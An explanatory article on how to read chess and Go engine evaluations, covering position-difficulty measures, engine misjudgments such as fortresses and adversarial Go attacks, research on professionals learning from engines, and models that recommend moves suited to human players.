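A hidden sacrifice is hard because it doesn't look like a move worth considering, so a better measure should take account of how moves look. *A Chess Metric*, a Lichess blog post, uses Leela's outputs for this purpose. The network's probability P stands for how natural a move looks, and Q is again the move's value, from −1 to 1. The post combines them into a score called ease, which is close to 1 when the natural moves are also good and close to 0 when they are traps. This formula reproduces the post's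 worked example:

ease = 1 − (sum over all moves of P^1.5 × (Q_best − Q) / 2)^(1/3).

In the example, the network gives 90 percent to a winning move and 10 percent to one that only draws. The winning move adds nothing to the sum, because its Q is the best available. The drawing move adds 0.1^1.5 × 0.5, or 0.0158. The cube root of that is 0.25, so the ease is 0.75. The post lists an ease of 0.83 for the starting position and 0.92 for a trivial rook ending.

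The author also reports a case where the measure failed. An intermediate puzzle scored 0.48 and a hard one 0.53, so the hard puzzle was wrongly ranked as easier. The author explains that the hard puzzle's first move is easy to find and the difficulty comes later, so a useful measure would have to follow the line for several moves. The author also acknowledges that Leela's first guess resembles the intuition of a very strong player, and a move that looks natural to a master may not occur to a beginner. A model of human play at the player's rating would be a better source for P.

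None of these formulas was fitted to the mistakes people make. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied those mistakes in endgames with at most six pieces, where a tablebase gives the true result of every move. It counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The data included 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by players in top tournaments.

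Their simplest measure of difficulty is the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the blunder rate should be

β / (c − (c − 1) × β).

The formula fits the data well with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives a blunder rate of 6 percent for amateurs and 1 percent for tournament players. When nine tenths are blunders, the rates rise to 38 and 8 percent. An engine may score both positions at 0.00, a draw, yet an amateur is six times as likely to blunder in the second.

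How often players blundered depended more on the position than on their skill. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. The program was right 75 percent of the time using the difficulty of the position, but only 55 percent using the players' ratings and 53 percent using the time left. When the researchers held the exact position fixed, the accuracy from ratings rose to 62 percent. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

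People are fairly good at recognizing such difficulty. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of endgames and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the program.

Blunder potential has its own blind spot, because it gives every legal move equal weight. The differences between the three measures are clearest in invented positions with 30 legal moves each:

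| Position | Beginner's chance of the best move, from the gap | Ease | Blunder potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obvious moves are equally good, and the rest lose | 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| An obvious recapture draws, and the rest lose | 99% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| A hidden sacrifice wins, and the rest draw | 95% | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The gap is 500 centipawns for the recapture and 300 for the sacrifice. For the ease figures, the network splits its probability evenly between the two obvious moves. In the recapture position, it gives 99 percent to the recapture and 1 percent to a losing move. In the sacrifice position, it gives 2 percent to the sacrifice and 98 percent to a drawing move. Only ease separates the recapture from the sacrifice, but it has the least evidence. The post tests it on seven positions, while blunder potential is based on millions of recorded decisions.

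### Positions the engine itself misjudges

In some positions the engine's evaluation is wrong even for engine play. The best-known kind in chess is the fortress, a setup that the side with more material can't break into. Even an extra queen doesn't help if the defender guards every square it could enter through.

Fortresses are difficult for a search that scores the positions at the end of each line. If White shuffles pieces for thirty plies and still has an extra queen, the network scores the final position as winning. White makes no progress in any line, but the search finds no draw until it comes within range of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The LessWrong post *generalisation isn't actually that important* shows a completely blocked position that a person can see is drawn, but Stockfish scored it as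 winning until the rule came within range. A commenter suggests that the problem lasted because Stockfish's developers accept changes that win more games in self-play, and fortresses are too rare for a detector to justify its added complexity.

The errors can be very large. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored a fortress at +7, then kept its score above +3 for more than 100 moves. A network of the kind Leela uses gave the same position a 76 percent chance of a draw and assigned a 93 percent probability to the only move that holds the draw. The Spectator reports that in an April 2025 game, Stockfish's evaluation showed a practically certain win over Leela when Leela gave up its queen to close the position, but the game was drawn after 132 moves. Luke McShane, the grandmaster who wrote the column,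 says that people can easily see why White's pieces have no way in.

These examples predate the current engine. Stockfish's developers state in the release notes for version 18 that it evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but they give no figures, and they don't mention fortresses in the notes for version 19. An old screenshot of a misjudged fortress is therefore poor evidence about today's Stockfish, though there is no published error rate to use instead. Engines also have trouble with some positions that aren't fortresses. *Diversifying AI* (2023) presents a set of positions that are hard for engines, including a mating pattern in which Black can delay mate with many pointless moves. A person sees that the delays change nothing, but the engine has to search through them.

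In Go, researchers found the errors by training a program to look for them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that was trained only to beat KataGo and loses to human amateurs. The opponent lets KataGo build a chain of stones that closes into a loop, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo overestimates how safe the loop is and defends it too late. The opponent won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 KataGo network that used 4,096 visits per move.

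In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of repairing this weakness. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made positions with such loops to the training games. Tseng and colleagues put a KataGo network through nine rounds of training against successively newer attackers, and they also trained a Go engine with a different type of network. The two kinds of extra training largely protected KataGo against attacks it had already met, but newly trained attackers beat all three defenses, mostly with variations on the loop. One attacker won 56 percent of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even though KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. A human expert could copy the attacks. The variations look much alike to human players, and beginners can easily learn to defend against them.

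KataGo has trained for more than two years since that network, so the 56 percent doesn't describe its current version. It also doesn't show how often the error occurs in ordinary games, since the attackers steer every game towards it. The more important finding for a reviewer is that this error can persist through a very long search. A longer search usually improves an evaluation, but here the network gets the same feature wrong in position after position.

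### What to check before trusting 0.00

The first check is whether the score is stable. An easy test for openings is Park's rule, which is to run the engine to depth 28 and see whether the score has stayed about the same since depth 20. Early scores can be far off. In Barthelemy's study of shuffled starting positions, the highest score was +5.89 at depth 10, but no position scored above about +1.16 at depth 15. Even at greater depth, one position fell from +0.81 at depth 30 to about +0.5 at depth 40. Go scores need the same check. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines scored as draws remained stable with more search, but some moves with nearly even win rates changed a lot. For a chess position with only a few pieces left, a tablebase immediately gives the result under perfect play.

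Playing through the main line then shows how the balance comes about. A score of 0.00 may mean that the position is quiet, or that White is a rook down and has to keep giving check to force a repetition. The engine can be set to show its best four moves at each turn, so that the reader can count how many keep the score near zero for each side. If White has to find the only good move three times in a row while Black can play almost any move, the position is level for engines but probably worse for White between club players. If White finds each of those moves 80 percent of the time, they will find all three only about half the time.

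The count needs some judgment, because a quiet retreat may be much harder to find than a recapture, even when each is the only good move. It helps to guess the move before looking at the engine's choice. The time a player spent on each move is also useful evidence. Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, so a long think often marks a position the player found hard.

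Readers can also look up how people have scored from a common opening position, for example in Lichess's opening explorer. White's baseline score in blitz between equal players is 51.5 percent rather than 50. A difference of 20 rating points between the two sides shifts the score by about 2 percentage points, as much as Park's median skew. With 100 games, chance alone often moves the score by 5 percentage points. It takes about 400 games to distinguish a skew of 5 points from chance, and about 2,500 for a skew of 2.

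A second engine of a different type rarely changes the verdict on a common opening. Park checked all 1,661 positions with Leela, using a fairly generous definition of level, and its verdict differed from Stockfish's on one. A second engine is more useful when the pawns are locked and one side is far ahead on material. If Stockfish reports +4 in such a position, the reviewer should play ten of its moves for each side. A score that stays at +4 while the pieces shuffle back and forth suggests a fortress, and the reviewer should then look for a square where the stronger side could break in. In Go, the reviewer should be just as suspicious of the win rate when there is a large loop of stones, even if the win rate is steady. Counting by hand how many moves each side needs to capture the other's stones is then a better check than running another few thousand visits.

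## How players use and misuse engine scores when they study

Even an accurate score from a long search can mislead a player who is studying. Most warnings about this come from players describing their own habits, and few of them tested their claims. There is better evidence about how engines affected top-level play. Databases hold the moves of Go professionals from long before strong engines appeared as well as after, so researchers can measure where the professionals improved and by how much.

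### Four common misuses

*How chess engines can mislead you*, a Lichess blog post, says many beginners think a score of 0.00 means a dead draw. According to the post, an ending with opposite-colored bishops, which is often hard for either side to win, can have the same 0.00 as a middlegame with much left to play for. The post's author also describes winning a tournament game with White after feeling in control throughout, though Stockfish gave only +0.2 in a position the author considered almost won.

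The claim about beginners rests on testimony. Park's data support the warning behind it, but neither the data nor a single win shows that the author was right to feel close to winning.

A second misuse is to chase tiny differences between moves. *Basic Reasons to Distrust the Engine*, by llama47, gives a chess test that anyone can repeat. White's best move is to capture a bishop with a pawn and promote it. Black recaptures whatever piece White chooses, so every choice leads to the same position. The engine still scored two of the choices about 0.2 pawns apart in the same search. In a level position, the Lichess formula converts 0.2 pawns to 1.8 percentage points. One example doesn't establish a margin for every engine and depth, but it proves that a gap this size can come from the search alone. A player who gives up a familiar opening move for one that scores 0.1 higher may be relearning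 the opening because of noise.

Players also copy the engine's first choice without learning what has to follow it. llama47 shows an ending in which White has a queen against a rook and wins with perfect play, but must first break into a setup that looks like a fortress and then win with a queen against a rook and no pawns. llama47 thinks most players below master level would fail. In a related position, the engine's choice is a pawn move, but llama47 suggests that the defender give up a knight for the last two pawns, because few opponents at that level could win the ending that remains. The first ending is a proven win in the tablebase, but the estimate of what people can manage is llama47's own.

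The fourth misuse is checking the engine before thinking. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020, described how professionals used to replay their games together and discuss which move was the mistake. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes his remark that engines had made this "almost meaningless", because the win rate now identifies the mistake at once. He considers that a great help, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* argues that engines are poor review partners because players let them do the thinking.

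Both views rest on personal testimony, and the studies below don't show which is correct because none recorded whether players looked at the score before forming their own opinion. Thinking first still has a practical advantage, because a player who has already seen the score can no longer find out whether their own judgment would have been right.

### Seeing the evaluations as well as the games

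Tournament rules forbid Go professionals to use engines during a game, so if their moves improve, they must have learned something beforehand. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, and for some time afterwards professionals could study its games but not run the program. DeepMind released more games in May 2017, including 50 that AlphaGo had played against itself. The open-source engine Leela Zero followed in October 2017, along with review tools such as Lizzie. Professionals could then load a game, see a win rate for each promising move, and try other moves to see how the engine would reply.

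In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) compared play before and after these two events, using 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they subtracted Leela Zero's estimated win rate after the professional's move from its estimate after its own choice. The average shortfall was 3.49 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounts for much of the total.

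The shortfall barely changed while professionals had only AlphaGo's games. After October 2017 it fell markedly, but only in the first 50 moves. The researchers saw no improvement between moves 51 and 140, where the shortfall is largest.

They also used South Korea's military service as a comparison. Men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professional players in the army had little time for engines and no powerful computer. The soldiers' play didn't improve. After October 2017, the other players' shortfall fell by 0.28 percentage points per move relative to the soldiers'. Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no measurable decline in the quality of their moves, which suggests that army life itself didn't cause the difference.

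For the months when only AlphaGo's games were available, the same comparison gives a relative gain of 0.08 points. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.34, which includes the gain of 0.28 found later. So the military comparison alone can't show that the evaluations helped more than the games did. The timing of the improvement among professionals as a whole is stronger evidence.

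Shin and colleagues overstate what the tools displayed when they conclude that professionals learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning. The tools showed candidate moves, win rates and variations, but no reasons. They also let players analyze positions from their own games, and by the time they were available, players had had longer to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The study can't separate these effects, but it suggests that experts can learn a good deal from numbers and variations without an explanation in words.

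Choi and colleagues put the turning point a few months earlier, in February 2017, when an update made the original Leela engine stronger than the best professionals. They analyzed the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before the update, moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30 percent. Their graph shows a rise in quality soon after the update, in months when the Korean study found little change. Both studies found that professionals improved once they could run a strong engine themselves, but they differ on exactly when.

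Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far below professional level, so more practice against a computer is unlikely to explain the later gains.

### Who improved

Professionals at every level improved, and the weaker ones improved slightly more. In the lowest fifth of the skill range, the loss per move fell by up to 49 percent, compared with up to 45 percent in the top tenth. Age made a clearer difference. Players under 27 at the time of the Leela update gained 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move more than older players. Chinese and Korean players also improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to the new programs.

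Choi and colleagues had no records of who used an engine, so they relied on age and nationality as stand-ins. Many older players surely used engines too, in which case the comparison understates the effect of using one.

Both studies measured quality with Leela Zero, an engine that many of the players had trained with. A professional who picked up its quirks would score better even if the moves were no stronger. Game results provide a check on this. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. With controls for rank and other differences, younger players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points, so some of the measured improvement turned into wins.

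None of this shows how much an engine helps an amateur. Professionals have years of training to help them interpret the numbers, and a player who can't see why a move is worth 4 percentage points may learn much less from the same display.

### Understanding or memorizing

Professionals could have improved just by memorizing the engine's moves, and some of Choi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After the Leela update, younger players' rate of matching the engine's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did. The extra rise was 2.5 points for the top three choices and 1.8 for the top five. The researchers take this as a sign that players learned the very best moves, but memorization would produce the same pattern.

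In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

They also recorded the first move at which each game departed from every earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before in the same order but the first ten had not, move 10 was the novel move. After 2016, novel moves came earlier, even though they should come later as the database grows and more sequences have already occurred.

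The quality of those moves also changed. The table shows their average quality compared with familiar moves from before strong engines, in percentage points of win rate. These figures adjust for the player and the move number.

| Type of move | Before strong engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before engines, professionals lost an average of 0.61 points when they left known paths. Afterwards they lost only about 0.09. They had become much better at choosing new moves, though these were still slightly worse than familiar ones, and by this definition a game has only one new move. The paper's title suggests that novelty made play better, but the paper leaves open whether novelty caused the improvement.

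Their tests of whether the improvement came from memorization are more convincing. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the engine's best move, which would have taken the player out of a memorized sequence. And 99 percent of games had reached a completely new position by move 21, yet quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.

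These tests don't exclude every kind of memorizing. Many professionals studied with Leela Zero, so a memorized move could differ from KataGo's first choice and still be excellent. Go players also learn standard corner sequences, which can come up even when the rest of the board is new. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorizing can't be the whole explanation, and their evidence supports that.

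The professionals used what they learned mainly early in the game. In both the Korean study and the longer one, the clear gains end around move 50. Choi and colleagues found the same decline in younger players' extra improvement, which averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves but 0.050 over the first 180. These figures imply an average of about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180, a tenth of the opening figure. Lessons from one opening carry over to the next because opening positions are similar from game to game, but middlegame fights vary much more, so players may learn little about one fight from the win rate in another.

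Learning from the same engines may also make players' games more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional games from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity. This is consistent with the rise in novelty, because players can all abandon the old openings early and still choose the same new ones.

Players can also choose better moves without being able to defend them. Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, said in a 2026 interview that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the remark as a reason for translating engine strategies into words. This is one champion's impression, and it concerns chess rather than Go, but the Go studies couldn't have detected the problem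 he describes because they measured players' moves and not their reasons for them.

### More complicated positions, and a misleading error count

Professionals have also begun to play different kinds of positions. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how far the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They treat each chain of connected stones, and each area still in dispute, as a node in a network. To find out how closely two nodes are linked, they add a stone at a random empty point and record how KataGo's ownership prediction changes around each node. They repeat this many times. The strength of the link is

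w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁ × Δ₂| × √(E₁ × E₂) / 19.

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in predicted ownership, and d is the distance between the nodes. L is a length that shrinks as the board fills, so distant nodes count for less late in the game. E₁ and E₂ depend on how many empty points are next to a chain or how large a disputed area is. The link is strong when the two predictions tend to change together, whether towards the same player or opposite ones.

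The researchers call the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix "tension". The tension is w for two nodes joined by a link of strength w, and 2w for three nodes all joined to one another by links of that strength. High tension means many areas depend on one another, so a single move can affect several of them.

Professional Go games since 2016 have more tension than earlier ones. The rise began around 2008, when Go programs had improved but were still well below professionals, and it was steepest from 2016 to 2019. AlphaGo therefore can't account for all of it. High tension also isn't a sign of skill in itself. Beginners' games have even more of it because their stones crowd together in messy local fights.

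Cerioli and colleagues compared errors in 200 professional games and 200 games from computer tournaments, counting as an error any move that loses more than 3 points by KataGo's estimate. The programs initially appeared to play worse, with errors on 21.0 percent of their moves against 5.0 percent for the professionals.

Most of that difference comes from positions where the game was already decided. A program that is nearly certain to win often makes moves that give up points, as AlphaGo did. A program that is hopelessly behind often invades areas it can't take, when a professional would resign. Both habits produce errors that don't affect the result.

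The researchers therefore followed each game only until one side's win rate first left the range from 10 to 90 percent. Suppose a program makes 2 errors in the first 70 moves, its win rate passes 90 percent, and it then makes 40 errors in the next 130. Its error rate is 21 percent for the whole game, but 2.9 percent while the game was still open. In the actual data, the cutoff lowered the programs' error rate from 21.0 to 2.1 percent, but the professionals' rate only from 5.0 to 4.4 percent, because professionals tend to resign lost games.

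The filtered figures are much fairer, but the two groups still aren't fully comparable. The programs varied from amateur to superhuman strength. Their games left the 10 to 90 percent range much sooner, so their average draws more heavily on early moves, when errors are rare. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but erred on 5 to 10 percent of moves between 80 and 150, and on nearly 15 percent around moves 170 to 190. Judging the moves with KataGo may also favor programs that work similarly.

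The paper's title also goes further than its evidence. The researchers give error rates only for professionals since 2016, so they can't show that today's players handle complicated positions better than their predecessors did. They do show that professionals now enter such positions more often and still make many of their errors when the fighting is most complex.

### Training against chess computers

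The best evidence for chess comes from an earlier period, when people mostly played against computers instead of reading their evaluations. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared players in Western Europe, where chess computers went on sale in 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who had almost no access to them until about 1989. The data cover over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

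Access to a computer raised a player's rating by about 11 points on average. Against an otherwise equal opponent, that lifts the player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.516. The measured effect is small partly because the researchers knew only who could have bought a computer, not who trained with one. The Western players' advantage appeared after 1977 and faded after 1989, as expected if computers caused it.

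Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited. This fits the fact that the Go professionals did not improve after Crazy Stone came out. Players with few tournaments nearby gained more, probably because they had fewer human opponents to practice against.

However, players with access to computers were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka's explanation is that computers play consistently and don't make the careless mistakes that tired people do. The early machines played at amateur level at best, so they made plenty of mistakes, but perhaps not the kind that people make. The result may also apply to engine review, since a player who studies only main lines never practices punishing the mistakes that real opponents make.

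### A review routine

The following routine puts these findings into practice. The first step rests on testimony, and the others draw at least partly on data.

1. Go through the game without the engine. At three or four difficult moments, write down who stands better and why, which move you would now choose, and what reply you expect. The Lichess post suggests looking for forced sequences first, then comparing material, king safety, pawn structure, piece activity, space, weak squares and initiative.

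2. Turn on the engine and find the point where the game was decided. In Go, the range from 10 to 90 percent is a reasonable guide. In chess, Lichess's win percentage passes 90 at about +6. Include the move that took the game out of the range, since it may be the most expensive mistake of all, but leave later moves out of any error count. If the losing side came back, keep reviewing, because the game was evidently still open for these two players.

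3. Look at the largest losses first and ignore differences of about 0.2 pawns. If the opening went wrong, spend extra time there. Those positions will come up again, and the opening is where professionals learned most from engines. In the middlegame, one or two decisive moments are enough.

4. Play the engine's move on the board and answer it with the reply you wrote down, even if the engine prefers another. Then find the best continuation yourself before checking it. This gives you practice against human replies, and it quickly shows whether you can follow up the move. If you can't, look for a simpler one.

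5. Return to the position a week later with the engine off, and have a friend choose a different reply from the one in the main line. This resembles the test that Shin and colleagues applied to professionals whose opponents had left the engine's path. If you can repeat the original moves but have no idea what to do after the new reply, you have memorized the line without understanding it.

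## Choosing a move the player can follow up

Chess players often take a move from an engine and then find they can't follow it up, as Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues note in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). A simpler move can solve this problem, but it may also give away the advantage. To choose between the two moves, a player needs an estimate of how each would turn out in a game between people.

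### Two values for one move

Suppose White, rated 1200, faces an equally rated opponent and is considering two moves. Move A wins by force, but only if White finds three difficult moves in a row. Missing any of them leaves White with a bad position and an expected score of 0.2. Move B trades pieces to reach an ending where White has an extra pawn. The ending is a draw with best play, but Black can easily make a mistake.

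The value of a move under perfect play is the result if both sides play their best from then on. It is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and an engine's evaluation is an attempt to estimate it. The human value is the expected score if people of a given rating play on instead. If White finds each of the three moves 70 percent of the time, White will find all three in 34 percent of games, and the human value of A is

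0.343 × 1 + 0.657 × 0.2 = 0.47.

If players rated 1200 score 0.65 from the ending after B, then B is the better choice for White by 18 percentage points. A stronger player should choose A:

| Player | Chance of finding each move | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1200 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Rated 2400 | 97% | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Perfect play | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For the player rated 1200, A becomes the better move once the chance of finding each of the three moves exceeds about 83 percent.

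A website's review would give this player the opposite advice. If the engine scores A at +5.00 and B at 0.00, choosing B lowers the player's winning chances by 36 percentage points under Lichess's formula and counts as a blunder. The measures of difficulty discussed earlier might show that A is hard to play, but they don't show whether the risk is worth taking. The human value does, because it includes both the games won and the games lost after A.

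### How human models predict moves and results

Researchers could measure human values directly by collecting games from the position. In the example, about 60 games after each move would usually be enough to tell 0.47 from 0.65. But most positions after the opening have occurred only once, so they train a human model on millions of other games.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known family of these models, Maia, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They kept AlphaZero's type of network but trained it on Lichess games instead of games it played against itself. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each network predicts the move a player of that rating will make and the player's chance of winning. Maia doesn't search, because even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage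 points.

The Maia networks predicted between 46 and 53 percent of the moves people played. Stockfish predicted 33 to 41 percent, depending on how deep it searched, and Leela at most 46 percent. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to its own rating. Every depth-limited version of Stockfish, however, predicted the moves of players rated 1900 better than those of players rated 1100, so weakening an engine to a beginner's level doesn't make it repeat the mistakes beginners make.

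Later models such as *Maia-2* (2024) and Allie cover all ratings with one network by taking the rating as an input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe Allie in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained it on 91 million Lichess blitz games to predict the next move, how long the player will think, whether the player will resign and who will win. Its predicted thinking times correlate well with real ones (r = 0.70). It predicts results about as well as Stockfish does after searching a million positions, although it learned only from human games. It has an advantage in this comparison because Stockfish doesn't use the players' ratings.

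The most accurate model so far for predicting human chess moves is Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, it predicted 57.1 percent of the moves, compared with 55.9 percent for Allie, 52.0 for Maia-2 and 51.6 for the original Maia. Part of the improvement comes from giving the network the seven previous positions as well as the current one, since people's earlier moves reveal their plans. In Go, KataGo has a network that imitates human players of a chosen strength and era. *Matilda* (2026) treats this network as the counterpart of Maia.

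These percentages count only how often the model's first guess was right. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that this measure misses the natural variability of human choices. That variability is essential for estimating how good a position is for human players. Suppose 55 percent of players find the right move in a position and 45 percent blunder. A model that always predicts the right move will be correct more often than not, but anyone who used it to play out the game would never see the blunder and would overrate the position. A good model of human play has to give the blunder a 45 percent chance.

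Recommended moves also take a human model into less familiar positions, because its training games contain few that arise after moves people rarely consider. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested how humanlike Maia's choices remain when it shares a game with a strong engine. Maia still preferred captures and checks, as people do, but it did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

### What to recommend, and when

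Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) turned human values into rules for giving advice in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Their starting point is the score a player can expect without help. This is the average of the human values of all the moves the player might make, weighted by how likely each one is. The gain from recommending a move is

gain = human value of the move − expected score without help.

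Suppose the player in the example would choose A 20 percent of the time, B 30 percent, and a third move, worth 0.45, the remaining 50 percent. Without help, the player's expected score is 0.51. Recommending B raises it by about 14 percentage points, while recommending A, the engine's choice, lowers it by 4.

If an adviser may help only once in a game, it is best to recommend the move with the highest human value in the position where the gain is largest. Someone reviewing a finished game can find that position by checking them all, but an adviser working during the game has to weigh the gain available now against what might be available later. If games of this kind usually reach a position where advice would gain 15 points, it makes sense to wait when advice would gain only 5 now.

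When an adviser may help several times, Narayanan and colleagues have it recommend a move whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. This rule is only an approximation, because the human value is calculated as if the player gets no more help after the current move. A lower threshold makes the adviser step in more often, which makes that assumption less accurate.

### The simulation on 500,000 positions

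To estimate the gains, the researchers further trained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games, with the players' rating as an input. They drew 100,000 positions from human games at each of five ratings, from 800 to 2400. In each position they compared the move the player had made, Stockfish's choice and the move with the highest human value. After each move, the human model played the game to the end 64 times, taking both sides at the original player's rating.

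The move with the highest human value scored best at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points at a rating of 800 but only about 0.3 at 2400. Two points is a lot to gain from a single move in a randomly chosen position. The advantage shrinks at higher ratings because strong players more often find the follow-up moves that Stockfish's choice requires.

One weakness of the simulation is that the same network chose the human-value rule's moves and played out the games. If the network wrongly predicts that beginners can't handle a certain kind of attack, it will avoid recommending that attack and will also misplay it when Stockfish recommends it. The simulation would count this as a success for the human-value rule.

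In a second simulation, the model received repeated help over full games, playing 2,560 games for each combination of rule, threshold and rating. At a rating of 800, the human-value rule did better than Stockfish's moves even when the adviser stepped in on up to half the moves. At 2400, it did better only when the adviser stepped in on up to about one move in 20. Once help was frequent enough, Stockfish's moves did better at every rating. A player who receives Stockfish's move almost every turn also receives the difficult follow-up moves, so the engine's assumption of perfect play is nearly true.

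In games at 800 with help on about 5 percent of moves, the positions where the rule applied were much more likely than others to have an exposed enemy king. The difference was smaller at higher ratings. The researchers suggest this may be because weak players need help to finish attacks that stronger players can finish themselves.

### The study with 20 players

Narayanan and colleagues then tested single recommendations on people. They recruited 20 players through local chess clubs: seven rated 800 to 1600, six rated 1600 to 2000, and seven rated 2000 to 2400, on a scale that made ratings from different websites comparable. Each played 30 games against the human model, from positions suited to their rating. Ten games began after the original human move, ten after Stockfish's choice, and ten after the move with the highest human value. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move.

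Players rated below 2000 scored significantly better after the human-value move than after either of the others. In the lowest-rated group, the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. For players rated between 2000 and 2400, the human-value move brought no benefit over Stockfish's.

These differences are far larger than those in the simulation because the researchers used only positions where the model predicted a gain of at least 20 points over both Stockfish's move and the player's likely choice. They did this because the expected difference in a random position is so small that detecting it might take tens of thousands of games. The study shows that the model can find positions where Stockfish's move is poor advice for club players, but not how often such positions occur or how much the advice would help over a whole game.

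The model had also predicted a benefit of at least 20 points for the top group, but none appeared. That group played 70 games after each type of move, so chance could shift the difference by about 17 points either way. The test could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, but it probably would have detected one as large as the model predicted.

The most likely explanation is that the human model underrates strong players, because it picks its moves without searching, while strong players calculate. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in Allie, which scored only 11 percent against opponents rated above 2400 when it played without search. When it searched longer in positions where people think longer, its strength came within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average, from beginner to grandmaster level. A human model without search will predict that a 2300 player will make mistakes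 in complicated positions that the player can handle, so it steers that player away from good moves. The error was reversed for the lowest group, who did even worse after Stockfish's moves than the model predicted.

The experiment also didn't test whether players would accept the advice, because the recommended move was already on the board when each game began. A player who sees a dull trade recommended over a forced win may ignore the advice. The experiment didn't test whether anyone played better afterwards in games without help, either.

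### Partners that leave playable positions

Hamade and colleagues studied the same problem from the strong partner's side, using a tag-team version of chess. Each team consists of a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays it. The partners can't consult each other, and the strong one therefore has to leave positions in which the weak one won't make mistakes. The weak partner was a version of Maia trained on players rated 1100.

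The researchers built three strong partners and matched each against a team led by Leela. The most successful one looked two plies ahead, averaged over who might be moving, and used Maia to predict the weak players' moves. Its team scored 66.5 percent, although it scored only 14 percent against Leela in ordinary chess. It gave up slightly more win probability per move than Leela did (1.37 percentage points against 1.16), but its weak partner gave up much less than Leela's weak partner did (3.37 against 4.21).

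Part of this success came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A trap can also have a high human value because opponents fall for it, just as B is worth 0.65 in the example only because opponents misplay the ending. A player who wants to win the next game may welcome such a recommendation, but it is less useful to someone studying to improve, since stronger opponents will avoid the trap.

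Hamade and colleagues also tried the two-ply partner with 23 models of individual Lichess players, while it still used the standard Maia network closest in rating. Its median score fell to 53.3 percent, but it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23. Partners designed for Maia lost when they were paired with a version of Stockfish weakened to Maia's strength, so a rating alone is not enough to describe a partner. Partners designed for a 1900-rated player also worked with an 1100-rated one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that it is safer to overestimate a player than to underestimate them. No humans took part in these experiments.

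### Advice that people follow only some of the time

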